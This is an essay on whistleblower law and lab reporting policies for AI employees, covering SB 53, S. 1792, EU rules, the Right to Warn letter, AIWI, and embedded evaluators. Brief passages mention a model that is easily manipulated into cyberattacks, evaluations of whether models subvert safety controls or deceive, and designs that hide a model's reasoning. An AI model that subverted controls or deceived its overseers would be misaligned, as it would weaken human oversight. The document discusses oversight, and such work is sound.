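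*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The criticism about eligibility is strong, since an employee's job title is a poor guide to what they might discover. But "illusion" goes too far, because SB 53 protects covered safety staff when they give warnings that most private-sector law does not protect, and it bars labs from forbidding those warnings by contract.

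The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group of people, including contractors, volunteers and suppliers' staff. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission had already opened an online tool in November 2025 for anonymous reports to its AI Office. The directive generally protects only reports of suspected breaches of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting such a risk may be a breach.

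Under the directive, revealing a trade secret is lawful if the report meets the directive's conditions and the reporter reasonably believes that revealing the secret is necessary. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example after official channels have failed to act or when the public faces imminent danger. An engineer in San Francisco could use the Commission's tool, but European law might do little to stop an American employer from firing them.

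### One document and four possible recipients

A hypothetical case from Bullock and Arnold illustrates these rules. A lab finds in internal testing that its new model, with a little manipulation, can carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the lab releases the model with safeguards that staff think are easy to evade. In the original example, the lab also misrepresents its test results. Suppose instead that it says nothing false and breaks no law, and that an engineer's only evidence is a report that also describes the model's design.

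The table shows the engineer's protection under US law. The SB 53 column assumes that the engineer has a covered safety role and that the danger is catastrophic.

| Recipient | Most existing US law | SB 53 | S. 1792, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Little or none | Protected | Protected if the lab failed to respond appropriately |
| Regulator | Little or none, and no clear immunity for the design details | Protected if the report goes to a federal authority or the state Attorney General | Protected on the same condition, but the design details are a risk |
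| Independent evaluator | None | None | None |
| Journalist | None | None | None |

Telling a manager reveals the least, especially if the manager already has access to the report. Most existing law still would not stop the lab from firing the engineer, because the danger is lawful. SB 53 might not help either, because damage of tens of millions of dollars is far below its $1 billion threshold. The engineer would need to argue that the attacks could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

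Unless the engineer suspects a violation of the law, they can't count on trade-secret immunity when giving a regulator a document that contains design details, even if the regulator keeps it confidential. If the company had lied about the tests, the engineer might suspect fraud or a breach of SB 53's rules against false statements, and could then give an official the same document with much more confidence. The law therefore offers better protection for revealing a model's design to report a minor offence than to warn of a potential disaster that involves no violation.

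An independent evaluator may understand the report better than any regulator, but none of the laws in the table treats evaluators as protected recipients. The lab could authorise the conversation, and the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to give auditors access to relevant records and staff. It would then be normal for an engineer to answer an auditor's questions, but taking the document to an evaluator the lab had not approved would still be risky.

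An engineer who discloses company secrets to a journalist has the least protection. Gitau and colleagues note that S. 1792 has no provision for going public, even when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The engineer could lose their job and face a trade-secret claim.

### Three gaps, and the case for keeping protection narrow

Sayidali and colleagues find three gaps in the federal proposals. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for stronger protection, so the article is advocacy. The bill's text still supports much of the article's argument.

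The proposals mainly help people who have already spoken. A lab could still ask staff to sign a sweeping confidentiality agreement that no court would enforce against a whistleblower, and many would obey it because they didn't know it was unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that such agreements deter people from reporting even when they are unenforceable. They want Congress to copy the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, which bars anyone from impeding reports to the commission, including through a contract. The commission brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI would target agreements like OpenAI's 2024 exit papers.

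The second gap concerns people the lab doesn't pay. S. 1792 defines an employer as someone who pays the covered person for work, which leaves out unpaid academics and invited testers. Staff of an evaluation organisation are also exposed, because the organisation pays them, not the lab. A lab that disliked their findings could cut off their access. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a lab's private systems or safety information under a written agreement. They compare this with the Supreme Court's decision in *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, which extended Sarbanes-Oxley's protection to employees of a public company's contractors.

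The third gap is equity, which can be worth far more than lab employees' salaries. S. 1792 forbids retaliation in the terms of employment or "post-employment", which may cover a company that takes back a former employee's shares. But the bill doesn't mention equity, and courts disagree about how to value it, particularly before it vests. Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence expressly defining such clawbacks as retaliation. This is their easiest proposal to accept, because it would reveal no secrets and cost nothing to a company that doesn't retaliate.

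Many lab employees also depend on their employer for a visa, so losing a job can mean leaving the country. Gitau and colleagues want to protect these workers while their complaints are pending, because a payment years later is little use to someone who has already had to leave.

In support of narrower protection, Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees steal valuable technical information and pass it to competitors with impunity. They consider it sensible that S. 1792 protects reports of danger only when they are made to the government or the company, even though this excludes reports to the media and watchdog groups. They also accept that the bill will probably not protect warnings about highly speculative harms.

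Nobody can retrieve a model design once it is public, which is a strong argument against protecting every disclosure to a journalist. Gitau and colleagues would therefore protect public disclosure only when official channels have failed, the danger is serious and imminent, or the employee reasonably believes that official reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. The last condition is fairly loose. An employee who had watched colleagues lose their jobs might reasonably expect retaliation and could go straight to the press with details a rival would want.

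The argument against protecting disclosures is much weaker when they go to independent evaluators, who can promise confidentiality and may already have the lab's permission to see similar material. Congress could protect reports to approved evaluators without protecting publication. It could also protect evaluators' own staff when they report to a regulator, which would give no one new access to a lab's secrets.

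## How could a lab keep its secrets and still let staff report?

Labs don't have to wait for Congress before they give staff a safer way to report. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, asked for one in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. They accepted that companies have secrets worth protecting, but complained that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

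1. Don't forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding vested equity.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let staff discuss risks openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about a risk after other processes have failed.

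In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a signatory and former OpenAI engineer, sorted these by the kind of information at stake. He defined trade secrets as knowledge of how a company's systems work that would help another organisation copy them. Confidential information is much broader, because it includes everything the company hasn't made public. If managers say openly at work that they don't care whether their AI makes fair decisions, that is confidential, but no competitor could build anything with it. Under the third principle, an employee could repeat it in public immediately.

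### When an employee could go public

The signatories accepted that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, staff should use it first and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They defended publishing such information only if no adequate process exists or the process has failed. In an example that Saunders approves of, an employee reports a concern, waits the 30 days that company policy allows for a reply, hears nothing and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as possible. He disapproves of an employee who ignores the process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property.

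Under this plan, the independent organisation would promise to keep what it heard confidential, but Saunders wants it to have enough standing to announce that several people had raised concerns and that the company was not behaving responsibly on a particular issue. This would give the public a credible warning while revealing almost nothing to competitors.

The signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, so the employee would often have to judge. Executives fear giving staff "carte blanche to release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing", according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025). Honest employees can also be mistaken. For example, in a lab that divides its research into compartments, someone may not know that another team has already fixed the problem.

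Such mistakes become more likely as more people know about a danger. Suppose 200 people know about one that the company is handling well, and each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the process has failed. If they judge independently, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will feel entitled to publish. Real colleagues would discuss the danger with each other, which would probably lower the figure, but the least patient person could still publish, and the others couldn't reverse it.

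Letting the company judge its own process would be worse, since it benefits from declaring that the process works. A fixed deadline removes some of the guesswork, but a company could meet it with a reply that promises nothing. The independent organisation is better placed to judge whether the company has dealt with a concern, because it would have seen the evidence. Unlike EU law, the letter also has no separate exception for emergencies, such as when someone learns that a lab will release a dangerous model in four days and so can't wait 30.

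### The AI Whistleblower Initiative

Employees can't tell whether a reporting process is adequate if they have never seen its rules. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that supports insiders at AI companies, began a campaign to get companies to publish those rules. AIWI's *AI Companies* asks for two levels of openness. At Level 1 a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, including whom it protects, who investigates and how to appeal. At Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and the share of reporters who later left.

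AIWI compared OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. All six had disclosed that they had a whistleblowing policy, but only OpenAI had published its policy, and none had reached Level 2. In December 2025 Anthropic published part of its policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) welcomed this as the first such publication not prompted by a scandal or regulator. The other four had still published nothing or only fragments. One AI company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

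AIWI argues that publishing these policies reveals no trade secrets, and knowing the route of a complaint seems unlikely to help anyone copy a model. Level 2 needs more care. If a lab received three reports in a year and announced that one of the reporters had resigned, colleagues might guess who it was. Combining several years' figures would reduce that risk.

AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggest that many don't know about, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One said that even asking about the system felt uncomfortable. Another said that managers were automatically told who had taken the training on how to report. People who talk to a whistleblowing group may be more distrustful than their colleagues, so the interviews don't show how common these worries are. Still, a lab that sends managers such notifications could stop immediately.

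AIWI also warns that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. But three-quarters of the people who received the commission's whistleblower awards in 2021 had also tried internal channels first, so internal reporters would make up most retaliation cases even if reporting internally carried no extra risk. The higher share among retaliation cases may reflect some extra risk, though the two figures describe different groups.

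AIWI runs a Contact Hub that helps individual insiders find free legal help, and offers grants towards their defence. Its Third Opinion service lets them put questions anonymously to independent experts, whom they help to choose, without revealing confidential information. An engineer might ask whether it is normal to run a cyberattack test without live monitoring, and find out whether the worry is reasonable before risking a job over it. The service is less useful for concerns about a secret model design, because a question precise enough to get a specific answer can reveal what the engineer is working on.

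AIWI has also collected 22 cases from AI and large technology companies. All six named insiders tried internal channels first, and some change at the company followed in every case. One of them, Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remained unemployed. In the other 16 cases, insiders went to journalists anonymously. AIWI drew on public sources, so the collection omits warnings that stayed inside a company and can't show how often speaking up works.

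### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, first published in October 2024, distinguished raising a concern from revealing a trade secret. The company replaced that three-page version with a much fuller one in January 2026. Anthropic's policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules that include its security commitments. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic has not published. The table draws on OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and on AIWI's account of Anthropic's policy.

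| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | For misconduct, managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or an anonymous line; for unresolved safety concerns, Compliance or the same line | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report concerns that officer |
| Anonymity | Two-way contact through the line, with no access to identifying metadata | Anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool |
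| External reporting | Any government authority, without telling OpenAI first | AIWI describes no external route |
| Who investigates | For misconduct, usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security; for safety concerns, Compliance reviews them with experts | AIWI names no investigator apart from the recipient |

OpenAI promises to protect good-faith reports to any government body authorised to receive them, and its policy mentions the California Attorney General's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues. But the policy doesn't list independent evaluators among the outside authorities, and it discusses going to the press only in an appendix on EU law. Staff may also struggle to enforce the promise. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that a company policy doesn't usually create legal rights, because US technology companies' contracts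 generally let them dismiss staff at will.

Anthropic and OpenAI both give reports to people who may have a conflict of interest. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, receives complaints that the company has broken the rules he helps to run. At OpenAI, the security staff may lead an investigation into a misconduct report. The company also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so an employee whose evidence is a copied document might reasonably hesitate to report. OpenAI says it checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a case, and the employee can choose to go to Compliance.

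OpenAI's review of safety concerns has a more serious weakness. It is meant to establish whether the right decision-makers have enough information, and OpenAI says it is not a formal investigation. Compliance could therefore have closed the case of the two employees who complained about poor monitoring, because the people with authority had read the warning and decided to go ahead. The policy sets out no appeal for someone who reports a concern and disagrees with the outcome.

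AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It praised the central role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines, including an update within 30 days. It also noted that the policy leaves out the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that California's SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide them anyway, but staff can't tell from the policy.

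### Making the channels safer

A lab can start by keeping the names of staff who report concerns away from the people who hunt for leaks. Compliance would hold the names and give the security team only what it needs to fix the problem. This works only if the security team can't find the names itself, so someone outside it should have to approve any search for who read a document that a regulator has asked about. That reduces the risk that a lawful report sets off a leak investigation. It also slows investigations and might let a thief go undetected, since a dishonest insider could file a complaint as cover. An exception for separate evidence of theft would help, if someone outside the security team decides when it applies.

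OpenAI promises its EU staff that it won't share a reporter's identity with anyone but authorised personnel without consent, unless the law requires it. AIWI found no equivalent rule for other countries, and extending this one would take little effort. An outside provider could also run the channel. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), only two of eight companies earned any points for using one, ten each.

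Anonymity won't help an employee whom the company has already identified and wants to dismiss. To protect such employees, a lab could ask an independent reviewer, such as a retired judge, to examine the evidence before it dismisses anyone who has raised concerns. The reviewer could read messages that neither side can safely publish, and compare the case with how the company treated other staff who shared similar material. This would make it harder for the company to use a minor breach as a pretext for dismissal. The lab could suspend the employee's access but keep them on full pay, so that the review wouldn't leave a suspected thief with access to the model weights.

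The review would cost money, and some employees would raise a safety concern only after coming under suspicion. Deciding whom it should cover is harder. A review for formal whistleblowers alone would have missed the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, because they described their outside contacts as ordinary work. If it also covered informal concerns, it would apply to almost everyone whose job is to look for dangers. That breadth seems justified for staff in safety roles, who can hardly do their jobs without raising concerns.

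Those dismissals also show why labs need written rules for contact with evaluators. Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. OpenAI says those people broke its rules, which they dispute. Rules that named the approved evaluators, the permitted subjects and the material that needs clearance would leave less room for such disputes. They would also protect secrets, because staff would know what not to send. However, researchers would lose some quick, informal conversations, and a lab could draft the rules so tightly that normal contact became an offence. At a minimum, the rules should never apply to conduct before staff received them.

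OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, includes protocols for employees' discussions with approved assessors. These protocols are a start, but they may not cover what staff can say to anyone else, and the October dispute concerned messages to an outside researcher.

Staff could warn more people with less risk to secrets if their reports left out design details. An employee could write a summary stating which test failed, when, and who knew, and put the technical evidence in a sealed annex for the few recipients who need it. The summary could go to a director or a legislator without helping a competitor. But the summary would be less convincing without the evidence, and removing details takes skill. If the lab did the editing, it might remove the embarrassing parts too. The method also works badly when the design itself is the danger staff need to report, such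 as one that hides a model's reasoning.

In those cases, someone outside the company has to be able to receive the secret and protect it. US intelligence agencies have dealt with this problem for decades. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee can take an "urgent concern" involving classified information to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send a credible complaint to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee can still approach the committees, but must follow instructions for doing so securely.

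Congress could give AI employees something similar, with an office that has secure systems and staff who understand the technology. The strict deadlines are worth copying, but the role of the agency's head is not. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the inspector general had found credible. An AI company's management should not be able to withhold complaints this way. The office would need money and scarce experts, and it would become a target for spies because it would hold several labs' secrets in one place. It could limit the damage from a breach by inspecting the most sensitive documents at the lab instead of keeping copies.

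### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs have also recently tried giving outside evaluators access to internal information. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It said evaluators should therefore see the evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can follow a model through training, speak directly to employees and report incidents.

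*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says that Anthropic can't veto the METR team's reports, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The power to redact mattered in METR's November assessment of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that the models were probably improving at around twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them.

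The public therefore got an important conclusion that the company didn't write, but has to take much of it on trust. Before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic socially, had too few staff and held no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The right to publish without a veto answers part of this criticism, but it doesn't remove the social ties, which METR has disclosed, and two and a half people are still too few to monitor a whole company.

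OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the November pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of four credible organisations but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise. One of the four, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own safety controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

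Another, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, has published its terms in detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the full version. Transluce can also tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

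That last right is valuable because it at least lets readers learn that something is missing. It is also an improvement on June 2026, when METR evaluated an OpenAI model under terms that gave the company a legal right to block conclusions about risk based on non-public information. METR said it had changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

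Embedded evaluators could make some whistleblowing unnecessary, and the lab's secrets would stay on its premises. The evaluators can find a problem in the records themselves, so no employee has to copy a file or contact a stranger. If an employee tells them about it instead, the conversation is part of an authorised assessment, and a report based on fifteen interviews doesn't reveal who raised it.

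But evaluators examine only what the agreement covers, and an employee may know about a danger somewhere else. Someone reviewing the quality of a lab's alignment tests, for example, might never learn that nobody was watching while the tests ran. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a particular problem, because a dangerous model may do harm before its release. Staff also have no clear statutory protection when they confide in an evaluator, so they need the lab's written permission to speak freely. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency and oversight.

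An evaluator who believes a redaction hides a serious danger may be in much the same position as a worried employee. Transluce could take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. If they refused to act, Transluce could say publicly that the redaction had affected its conclusions, but it couldn't reveal the danger without breaking its agreement.
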